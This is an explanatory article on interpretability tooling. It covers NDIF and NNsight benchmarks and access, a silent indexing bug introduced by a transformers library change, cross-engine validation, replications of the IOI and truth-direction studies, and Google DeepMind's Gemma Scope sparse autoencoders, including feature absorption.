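Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered Anthropic's Garcon unsafe for sharing, because it ran any code a researcher sent and one person's code could interfere with another's. Every Garcon user therefore needed a separate copy of the model. An intervention graph is much more restricted. It is a list of operations to apply during one run, and it changes activations without permanently changing the model. Users can't reach the shared parameters directly, only a copy of them, and the next person's run starts from the original model. (The argument was about recorded graphs. Now that NNsight runs the researcher's lines more directly, the server presumably needs other protections against harmful code.)

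Sharing also saves GPU time. A researcher who reserves a machine on a university cluster occupies its GPUs even while reading plots and fixing bugs, and has to load the model again next time. A request to NDIF may take a fraction of a second, and the same GPUs can serve everyone else between one person's requests.

However, users of the 2025 version had to wait their turn, because the service ran requests one at a time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once on a single GPU, each asking for the output of a random layer on a prompt of at most 24 words. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to run several users' prompts through the model together, with each graph able to access only its own user's rows, but the system they tested didn't do this.

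A shared copy of a model makes it easier to repeat an experiment. NDIF already runs most of the computing environment that Donoho wanted researchers to be able to reconstruct, and a second group can send the first group's code to the same loaded model. The two groups still have to agree on what to measure, because NDIF computes whatever metric the researcher writes and has no standard task or score.

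### What the speed tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI examples. They first compared NNsight, running locally, with TransformerLens and two other libraries for reading and changing activations, pyvene and baukit. All four ran on the same machine with four H100 GPUs. The table gives the time in seconds to load each model, then to patch the batch.

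| Library | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 / 0.073 | 6.1 / 0.220 | 4.5 / 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 / 0.074 | 6.3 / 0.222 | 5.7 / 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 / 0.205 | 21.6 / 0.208 | 20.6 / 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 / 0.073 | 6.4 / 0.227 | 6.0 / 0.335 |

In the 2025 paper's tests, the libraries took about the same time to patch the two larger models, but on GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the rest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the patching times about equal and don't discuss this exception. They attribute TransformerLens's slow loading to a weight conversion that TransformerLens 3.0 has since dropped, so the difference in loading time may well be smaller now. A few seconds of loading is a poor reason to choose a library anyway, and they advise choosing by features and ease of use.

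The second test compared running NNsight locally with running it on NDIF, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading the largest model took 23.7 seconds locally. On NDIF, where the model was already in memory, setup took 0.4 seconds. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the remote service is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and up. In their timings, though, loading a model and patching a single batch was already faster remotely at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.0 seconds in total compared with 1.3 locally.

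But the patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, because the request and the results have to travel over a network. For Llama 3.1 70B, loading took 43.617 seconds locally and 0.695 remotely, while each patched batch took 1.992 seconds locally and 2.369 remotely. The number of batches at which the local machine catches up is

$$n = \frac{43.617 - 0.695}{2.369 - 1.992} \approx 114$$

This figure is rough because the timings vary (the same calculation for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model gives 27). A sweep over every layer and token position can easily take more runs than that; Nanda's on GPT-2 small took 204. So a researcher who already has the GPUs and plans a long experiment could finish sooner on their own machine, although bundling runs into a session would cut some of the network delay. Researchers who don't have the GPUs benefit more, but a speed test can't measure that benefit.

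The last comparison was with Petals, a service in which volunteers each host some of a large model's layers. On Petals, the researcher's code runs on their own computer, so each activation they want to change has to be sent to them over the network and sent back afterward. NDIF makes the change where the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of both systems on the same server, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two performed about equally at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

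NDIF can send much less data over the network than Petals. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the activations at one layer for 32 prompts of 17 tokens come to about 4.5 MB, and Petals moves them in both directions. NDIF can compute the logit differences on the server and return 32 numbers. The comparison is a little unfair to Petals, whose developers built it mainly for ordinary text processing. NDIF's advantage also depends on the researcher asking for small results. Saving the residual stream after all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, for 100,000 tokens of text, would produce 26 GB, which takes about seven minutes to download at 60 MB per second.

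### NDIF in 2026

A grant from the US National Science Foundation funds NDIF. The Northeastern team develops it, and it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in total. That is a small part of the supercomputer, for which NCSA's *Delta* lists eight such H200 machines and a hundred such A40 machines.

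Researchers get access with a free key, and NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 in several sizes as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. The mid-2026 list marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the two largest models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), as "warm". Hot presumably means that the model is already in GPU memory, and warm that it needs time to load first. Some arrangement like this is necessary because the machine can't hold both of the largest models at once. Its eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, while Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at two bytes per parameter and DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 GB even at one byte.

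Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so someone who used only the standard list would still be well behind the best open models. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also offers to load models on demand, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during a model's training). Its examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, FLUX.1. This helps more than a longer fixed list would, because a group can ask for the model its question requires.

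NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that use "NDIF and NNsight", while its list of research using NDIF has 32. The larger number probably includes people who ran NNsight on their own hardware, perhaps on GPT-2, so the smaller one is more informative about access to large models. Even 32 papers is a respectable number for a service that was running a pilot program in 2024. Neither count shows whether the typical interpretability paper now studies a better model. Finding that out would require repeating the 184-paper survey.

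Anyone can install NNsight, and the code for NDIF's servers is also public. But only researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the computing power that the National Science Foundation pays for. Workbench is a browser tool for people who would rather not write code.

### A European copy

Researchers in Germany tested whether another institution could run the same system. *eDIF* describes their pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences, which ran within a master's program from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The team followed NDIF's public setup guide on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. They invited applications by email and on Discord, received 29, and chose 16 researchers from seven countries.

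Use grew over the six weeks and passed 700 requests in one day near the end, which is still only about one every two minutes. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some that were split across several GPUs crashed. Downloading saved activations could take up to 30 minutes. Participants asked for automatic retries, compressed downloads, and a way to switch models during a session.

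The server also wasted a lot of memory, because two models couldn't share a GPU. GPT-2 small, whose weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48 GB card. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took two cards and a 70-billion-parameter one took five, so these three models filled the machine. The team found the right number of cards for each model by trial and error.

Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 and the system's intuitiveness at 4.0. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. These numbers are weak evidence. The organizers picked motivated people whose experiments would fit the hardware, and gave them free computing. The time savings are the participants' own guesses, with no comparison group. Few of the 16 participants gave feedback. The published percentages (83.3%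 had partly integrated the system into their research, for example) fit six respondents, so the ratings may well come from about six people.

The participants mostly used GPT-2, whose small version runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. They may just have been learning the system on small models first, as NDIF recommends, but a six-week pilot with that pattern of use provides little evidence about research on very large models.

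A small university team got NDIF working from the public code and instructions, which is evidence that others can copy the system. The team also got NDIF's core parts running on AMD chips at another university's supercomputer, with fairly small changes to the model code. The supercomputer's rules were harder to work around. They limited computing time to fixed slots, whereas a service like NDIF has to stay on, and they banned the container software that NDIF depends on. This supports NDIF's case for a dedicated service, because ordinary academic supercomputers aren't set up for many people to share a model that stays loaded.

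### Closed models

NDIF can't host a model whose owner keeps the weights private, so its users can study Llama and DeepSeek-R1 in detail, but not the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Bau hoped in 2024 that NNsight would eventually help researchers study closed models too. He was concerned that outsiders can't examine these models, but he also saw a problem with releasing the weights, because a company can't recall an open model after people start to misuse it, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He proposed that companies or trusted third parties host closed models behind the NNsight interface, so that researchers could read and change activations without receiving the weights.

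A company might worry that somebody would use this access to copy its model. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 GB a day for all users combined, copying it would take everyone's full allowance for 200 days, which would give the host plenty of time to notice. Bau argues that legitimate research needs only small downloads, because the analysis can run on the server. The pilot in Ansbach suggests that researchers would need time to adjust to working this way. Its participants were downloading so much data that they had to wait half an hour, and a single 26 GB set of activations would use up more than two days of the shared limit.

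In their 2025 paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues repeated the invitation to companies and called the arrangement technically feasible. All the models NDIF offered in 2026 were still open-weight.

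## Silent errors in shared libraries, and how they are caught

NNsight runs Hugging Face's own model code from the Python library transformers, and TransformerLens has done the same since version 3.0 introduced TransformerBridge. In 2025, Hugging Face made a small change to the library, and many interpretability experiments began to compute the wrong thing without an error message.

### One index, two meanings

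Before version 4.54 of transformers, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, a Python container that holds items in a fixed order. The first item was the residual stream as it left the layer, so researchers wrote `[0]` after the layer's output to get it. Clément Dumas reports in *nnterp* that since version 4.54 these layers have instead returned a tensor, the table of activations itself. Python also accepts `[0]` after a tensor, but there it selects the first entry along the first dimension, which is the first prompt in the batch.

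Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts of 17 tokens through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and wants to add a direction `v` to it after the sixth layer:

```python
with model.trace(prompts):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output[0]
    hidden[:] = hidden + v
```

With the tuple, `hidden` is a 32-by-17-by-4,096 table covering every prompt. With the tensor, it is a 17-by-4,096 table for the first prompt, and the other 31 prompts run unchanged. If adding `v` would move the logit difference by 3.2 on each prompt, the batch average moves by only 0.1, and the researcher may well conclude that `v` has little effect. Trying the code on a single prompt first wouldn't reveal the error, because with one prompt the intervention is the same in both versions.

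Other edits to `hidden` go wrong in other ways:

| Line of code | With the tuple | With the tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden[:] = hidden + v` | adds `v` at every token of all 32 prompts | adds `v` at every token of the first prompt |
| `hidden[:, -1] = 0` | clears the last token's vector in all 32 prompts | clears one dimension out of 4,096 at each token of the first prompt |
| `hidden[:, -1, :] = 0` | same as the line above | stops with an error |

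The second line used to set 131,072 numbers to zero and now sets only 17. The third line used to do the same as the second, so whether researchers got a warning depended on how they usually punctuated their code.

Bau may have run into the same change on NDIF. In *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution*, he reports requesting `layers[0].output[0]` from Llama 3.1 8B for a two-token prompt. The result had shape [1, 2, 4096] on his own machine and [2, 4096] on the server. A newer version of transformers on the server would produce this difference, though Bau doesn't identify the cause. NDIF advises people to develop a method locally and then move it to the service, which is when they would encounter the problem.

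Some programs crashed, which is better than producing a false result. The GitHub user sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an NVIDIA example that substitutes its own layer for Llama's. The substitute still returned a tuple, and the program crashed when transformers treated it as a tensor. (This fix dates the change to version 4.57, perhaps because nobody had run the example on the versions in between.)

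### How one change reaches many studies

Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describe an effort to make the library smaller and faster, which cut the files for the standard Llama models to about 500 lines. As part of that effort, Hugging Face moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention weights, out of each model's main code. A layer with no optional outputs to return presumably no longer needed to return a tuple. The new return type isn't among the six breaking changes listed in the notes. It didn't matter to people who only generate text, because the text stayed the same, but interpretability researchers depend on the model's intermediate values.

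A study could go wrong without anyone editing its code, because rerunning an old notebook after a fresh installation would combine the new library with the old `[0]`. Many groups used the same index because it had been the right way to get the residual stream, so the same mistake could appear in all their results at once. Groups that had written their own versions of Llama would have avoided this error, as did users of TransformerLens's old `HookedTransformer`, which didn't run Hugging Face's layers.

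Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't name any. No published result is known to be wrong because of the change. This is only mildly reassuring, because a typical symptom would be an effect that looks too small, and researchers are less likely to publish a weak effect or be asked to check it.

The obvious precaution is to record the exact version of every library an experiment uses and install those versions when repeating it. The NVIDIA fix added a list of these versions. But people can't always stay on an old version. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user who had to upgrade transformers for security reasons reports getting different outputs from the same GPT-2 model on the same input. The outputs seemed to differ only at masked positions, which a model is meant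 to ignore, but the differences still changed the scores of a classifier built on top.

Upstream changes also arrive faster now. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* announced weekly minor releases instead of one every five weeks. Some later release notes are more helpful to people who work on model internals. For example, Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* lists a change to one function inside the attention code as breaking. But somebody still has to read the notes, and return types remain inconsistent. In NNsight 0.8.4, a GPT-2 layer's output is a plain tensor, while the attention module inside it still returns a tuple and needs the `[0]`.

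### Exact numbers or uniform names

Dumas describes a trade-off between two ways of building an interpretability library. Rewriting each model, as TransformerLens originally did, gives uniform names but may change the numbers slightly. Running the original code, as NNsight does, keeps the numbers exact, but names vary between models and changes like the one in 4.54 can affect researchers.

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives an example of the numerical problem. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, sending the token through a different part of the network. With 16-bit numbers, the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the original model. That is very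 small compared with the IOI logit difference of 3.56, but a standard deviation can hide a few tokens with much larger errors. TransformerLens recommends using higher precision or leaving the weights unprocessed. One processing step, folding LayerNorm, changes the rounding even though it would make no difference in exact arithmetic.

Dumas built nnterp to combine exact numbers with uniform names. It is built on NNsight and runs Hugging Face's code, using a dictionary for each architecture to translate the original names into a common set close to Llama's. For example, GPT-2's `transformer.h` becomes `layers`, and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`. For more than 50 model variants, `model.layers_output[5]` gives the residual stream after the sixth layer, whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. The original names also still work. However, `model.layers[5].output[0]` can still cause a silent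 error, because it selects only the first batch item when the layer returns a tensor.

### What a check at load time can prove

nnterp also runs some quick tests whenever someone loads a model. According to Dumas, they caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out. They check four things:

1. **The outputs have the expected shapes.** A layer should return a table of prompts by tokens by dimensions. This test can catch a missing dimension, but the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all have the same shape, so it can't tell them apart.
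2. **Attention probabilities sum to 1.** They would also do so in a table taken from the wrong layer.
3. **Interventions affect the output.** This shows that an edit reaches the rest of the model. Overwriting the wrong activation would usually change the output too.
4. **Skipping layers preserves causality.** Dumas doesn't elaborate, but the point is presumably that skipping a layer should change only what the model computes afterwards.

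Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle errors can get through, particularly in identifying a model's parts and reading its attention probabilities. To read those probabilities, nnterp must find a variable by name inside Hugging Face's attention code, so a new release that renames the variable can break it. According to NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing*, the attention tests run only if the researcher has turned on access to attention probabilities, which also means using a slower version of attention.

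The tests come with the nnterp package, so researchers can run them on their own models. But they protect only people who use nnterp, and there may not be many. Its GitHub repository had 72 stars in January 2026.

### Checking one engine against another

On 31 August 2026, Neuronpedia publicly released interp-engine, the software that runs the experiments on its website. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standardized hook points that work across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The engine runs models through vLLM, a system for serving language models quickly, and Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

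A fast engine is useful for research only if its activations are correct. The Neuronpedia team compared the engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and the transformers library. They plan to repeat the comparisons periodically, and the scripts are public.

This kind of test can find errors that nnterp's four checks can't. If two engines give different numbers for what should be the same activation on the same prompt, something is wrong, even if both tables have the right shape. The comparison doesn't show which engine is at fault, and small differences may just be rounding, so someone has to choose a tolerance and investigate. Agreement is stronger evidence when the engines share less code, because two libraries that both wrap transformers would reproduce the same mistake in transformers. vLLM has its own versions of many models, which makes interp-engine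 a better check on the others but also means it needs more checking itself.

Lin reports that the team discovered and helped resolve "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines." The announcement doesn't identify the engines, models or errors, or mention any affected studies. The fixes help future users of those engines but don't correct results already computed with them, and researchers who have published such results can't tell whether to rerun anything. A short public list of each error, with the affected versions and models, would let them check their work.

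Shared code still seems clearly better than having each group write its own hooks. A mistake in one group's hooks stayed in that group's papers, but nobody else ran the code, so nobody else was likely to find it. A mistake in a shared library can distort dozens of studies, but hundreds of people might notice it, and it can be fixed in one place. The 4.54 change, for example, reached many experiments at once, but one developer's automatic tests caught it within a day. Most of the damage probably occurred because other people weren't running those tests.

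### Two published studies, rerun in Murano

Even when a library computes activations correctly, a researcher can feed the wrong ones into the next stage of an experiment. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that addresses this problem. Murano, released in August 2026 by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, represents an experiment as a pipeline, an ordered list of steps such as recording activations, patching a head and computing a score. Each step declares which named results it needs and which it produces. Before running a step, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type, and it warns if the step would overwrite another's result. It doesn't check whether a step's output has the declared type.

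Makou and colleagues tested the framework by repeating parts of two earlier studies. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, they replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a corrupted prompt. The three heads whose replacement lowered the logit difference most were the three main name movers Wang and colleagues had reported. The two whose replacement raised it most were the reported "negative" name movers, which work against the right answer.

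They also looked at the heads that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads act on the name movers' queries, which determine where a head attends. Patching this route lowered the logit difference for two of the three name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, and raised it by 4.9% for the third. Replacing all three name movers with their average outputs barely changed the result (from 3.484 to 3.520), so this test doesn't show that the model needs them. That fits the earlier finding that backup heads take over when the name movers are knocked out.

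The second study was Marks and Tegmark's 2024 work on how Llama 2 13B represents truth. They had averaged the model's activations on true statements, subtracted the average on false ones, and used the difference as a "truth direction". Adding it to the residual stream should make the model treat a false statement as true. The score is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes:

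| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These agree closely. Makou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations to separate true from false statements. Across 24 comparisons with the original accuracies, the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points, which is a lot for the same model and method. They used fixed prompts and settings and didn't test how much the results depend on them, so the cause could be the software, the data split or some detail of the training.

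The IOI result is reassuring about the tools as well as the circuit, because experiments with two quite separate code bases found the same five heads. Wang and colleagues used TransformerLens's own version of GPT-2, while Murano uses Hugging Face's version through nnterp and NNsight. Murano's code for the head experiment is shorter, at 17 statements compared with 35 in plain NNsight, although Makou and colleagues caution that such counts don't measure usability or reproducibility.

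### Several standards for the same names

A researcher who wants the output of the attention part of the sixth layer now has at least six ways to ask for it:

| Library | Name |
|---|---|
| NNsight, GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h[5].attn.output[0]` |
| NNsight, Llama | `model.model.layers[5].self_attn.output[0]` |
| nnterp | `model.attentions_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens, old names | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` |
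| TransformerLens, new names | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` |
| Murano | `L5.self_attn` |

interp-engine adds its own list of 34. Each scheme is consistent within its own library, and each was a reasonable response to the inconsistent names in the original models. But anyone who moves an experiment between libraries has to translate the names, and a wrong translation is another error that may not produce a message. Attention output and residual stream have the same shape, so code written for one will usually run on the other.

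New naming schemes are likely to keep appearing because tools have become easy to make. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool with AI often takes a few dollars and a good prompt, and that the resulting tools are hard to find and poorly organized. Some schemes are also converging. Murano builds on nnterp's names, which were already close to Llama's, and nnterp's repository is now under the NDIF team's account.

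## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders trained once and given to everyone

Many interpretability tools now take little compute to build, but training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of a modern language model still takes a lot. Google DeepMind has done this for its open-weight models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and released the results as Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which anyone can download.

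Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, not to a single concept as researchers had hoped. But only a few concepts matter at any one moment. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the first release, gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when someone asks about Einstein but probably not when it writes about omelettes. An SAE can therefore describe each activation with a few features. Researchers don't choose these features in advance, but work out what each one means afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

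### Encoder, threshold, decoder

Both releases use a design called JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Suppose the activation $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers and the SAE has $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

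The encoder gives each feature a raw score $z_i$, and each feature has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. The feature's strength $f_i$ equals $z_i$ if the score is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by $f_i$ and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

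The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, $\|f\|_0$, multiplied by $\lambda$, the penalty for each one.

Here is a made-up example with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, the biases are zero, every threshold is 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The activation is $x = (2, 0.3)$.

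1. The raw scores are 2, 0.3 and −1.42.
2. Only the first exceeds 0.5, so $f = (2, 0, 0)$.
3. The reconstruction is $(2, 0)$, with a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$.
4. The loss is 0.09 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which sets only negative scores to zero. It would keep the second feature too and reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but two active features would add 0.2 to the loss, making it slightly higher overall. A ReLU SAE could zero out the second feature by lowering its bias by 0.5. But then on the activation $(0, 2)$, where the second feature really is present, its strength would be 1.5 instead of 2. JumpReLU avoids this because its threshold determines only whether a feature is active, not how strong it is.

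The threshold is hard to train because training normally adjusts each parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the loss, since no score lies between the old value and the new one. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, though, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. In the example, keeping the second feature at strength $s$ adds 0.1 to the loss and dropping it adds $s^2$, so the two are equal when $s$ is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. Training would lower that threshold from 0.5 toward 0.32.

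### Measuring the reconstruction

The first common measure of an SAE is its L0, the average number of active features per token. The second is loss recovered. To compute it, researchers replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the measure as

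$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

This percentage can be misleading. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5, the SAE raises it to 2.8, and zeros raise it to 10, as they might in the residual stream. The SAE recovers 1 − 0.3/7.5 = 96% of the loss. Another SAE that does the same damage in a single MLP, where zeros raise the loss only to 3.1, would recover just 50%. The Gemma Scope team mainly reports the increase itself (0.3 in both cases), which it calls delta loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical paper, finds that delta loss is consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, probably because each of those outputs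 is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in one does limited harm.

A third measure is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for twelve Gemma Scope SAEs, all for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They miss between 12% and 29% of the variation. At layer 12, an SAE with about 16,000 features, 42 of them active on average, misses 24.5%. A version with about 82 active features misses 20.6%, and one with four times as many features in total but only 38 active misses 21.3%. So a user can get a better reconstruction from more active features, which makes each activation harder to read, or from a larger SAE, which takes more computing.

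These numbers don't measure whether the features mean anything. *SAEBench* (2025), a paper on evaluating SAEs, describes a good balance of sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and the Gemma Scope team acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

### What the first release cost

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe it in *Gemma Scope* (2024). They trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. The models have 26 and 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs of two sizes at each place, for a total of 408. They also trained some SAEs with up to a million features, and others for three layers of the 27B model and for the chat version of the 9B model. Counting versions with different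 L0, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. The main release has over 30 million features, though many of them probably overlap.

Each SAE was trained on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The whole project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a single GPU doing 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 19 years to do a fifth of that.

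Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. They did this partly for convenience, because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings. They calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running Gemma over the text again. Someone who already knew the right settings could compute the activations as needed and store very little.

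Most users save less than these totals because they need only a few SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, processing 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, plus the time to run Gemma itself. A well-equipped university group could train an SAE this way for one layer, after a lot of engineering. It couldn't train SAEs for every part of every layer, which Lieberum and colleagues consider essential for ambitious work such as tracing circuits. Smaller groups probably couldn't train even one SAE this large, so they benefit the most.

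### The feature that missed "short"

Within about two months of Gemma Scope's release, an outside group had used it to find a serious problem with SAEs. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, which are easy to check, and looked for features that tracked each letter.

In one of the layer 3 SAEs, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction pointed about a fifth as much toward "starts with S" as feature 6510's did, but on "short" it was about five times as strong as feature 6510 usually is, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching feature 1085 off no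 longer had much effect on the model's answer.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested. The training loss explains why it happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation on the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active features, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single feature that points along the sum, for a penalty of $\lambda$. Training favors the second solution, so the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". This is a minor nuisance for spelling, but it would be a problem for someone relying on a feature to detect every case of deception.

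Another weakness of the first release was that some JumpReLU features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up fewer than 0.06% of the features in an SAE with 131,000, which is at most 78. However, if about 50 features are active on the average token, 78 such features would account for about eight or more of them.

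Another problem was that the team had trained the chat model's SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as chat messages instead of on real conversations. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, report that further training on real chat data made the SAEs better at detecting harmful requests.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second release, on 19 December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs in the same three places as before, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of SAEs, including some with a million features. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and training over a trillion parameters in total.

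The main remedy for absorption is Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the SAE to reconstruct each activation several times, first with only an early group of features, then with larger groups, and finally with all of them. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" isn't. On the word "short", the first group's squared error is 1 if "starts with S" is active and 2 if it is inactive. Leaving it inactive still reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$, but now adds 1 to the error, so absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Absorption can still happen between two features that always appear in the same groups. This is a reason to prefer the more modest claim in the Google DeepMind team's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, that the technique helps reduce absorption, to the main announcement's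 claim that it resolves certain flaws.

In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues also changed training to aim for a chosen L0 and added a penalty for features that are active too often. The aggressive form of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, the team took user prompts from two public datasets, had Gemma answer them, and continued training the base models' SAEs on the resulting conversations.

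The release also includes several tools for following a computation from one layer to the next:

- **Transcoders** are available for the MLP in every layer. Some have an extra "skip" connection, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, that handles the part of the MLP's behavior that is a simple linear function, so the features only have to explain the rest.
- **Crosscoders** cover four layers of the residual stream at once. They are meant for features that the model spreads over several layers, which separate SAEs might represent only partially.
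- **Cross-layer transcoders** predict the MLP outputs of the whole model. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

A researcher can load an SAE with one function call, but has to choose among many versions. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's instructions that come with the files, generally recommends a "medium" L0, or 30 to 60 active features. The highest setting means 60 to 150 active features in these instructions but 90 to 150 in the team's announcement. Each SAE's configuration file gives the exact L0, which is the value to report in a paper.

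### Why DeepMind released it anyway

Nine months before the second release, the same team announced that it was giving basic SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues had found that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests, and other groups had also reported disappointing results. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, though the team later trained both for Gemma 3.

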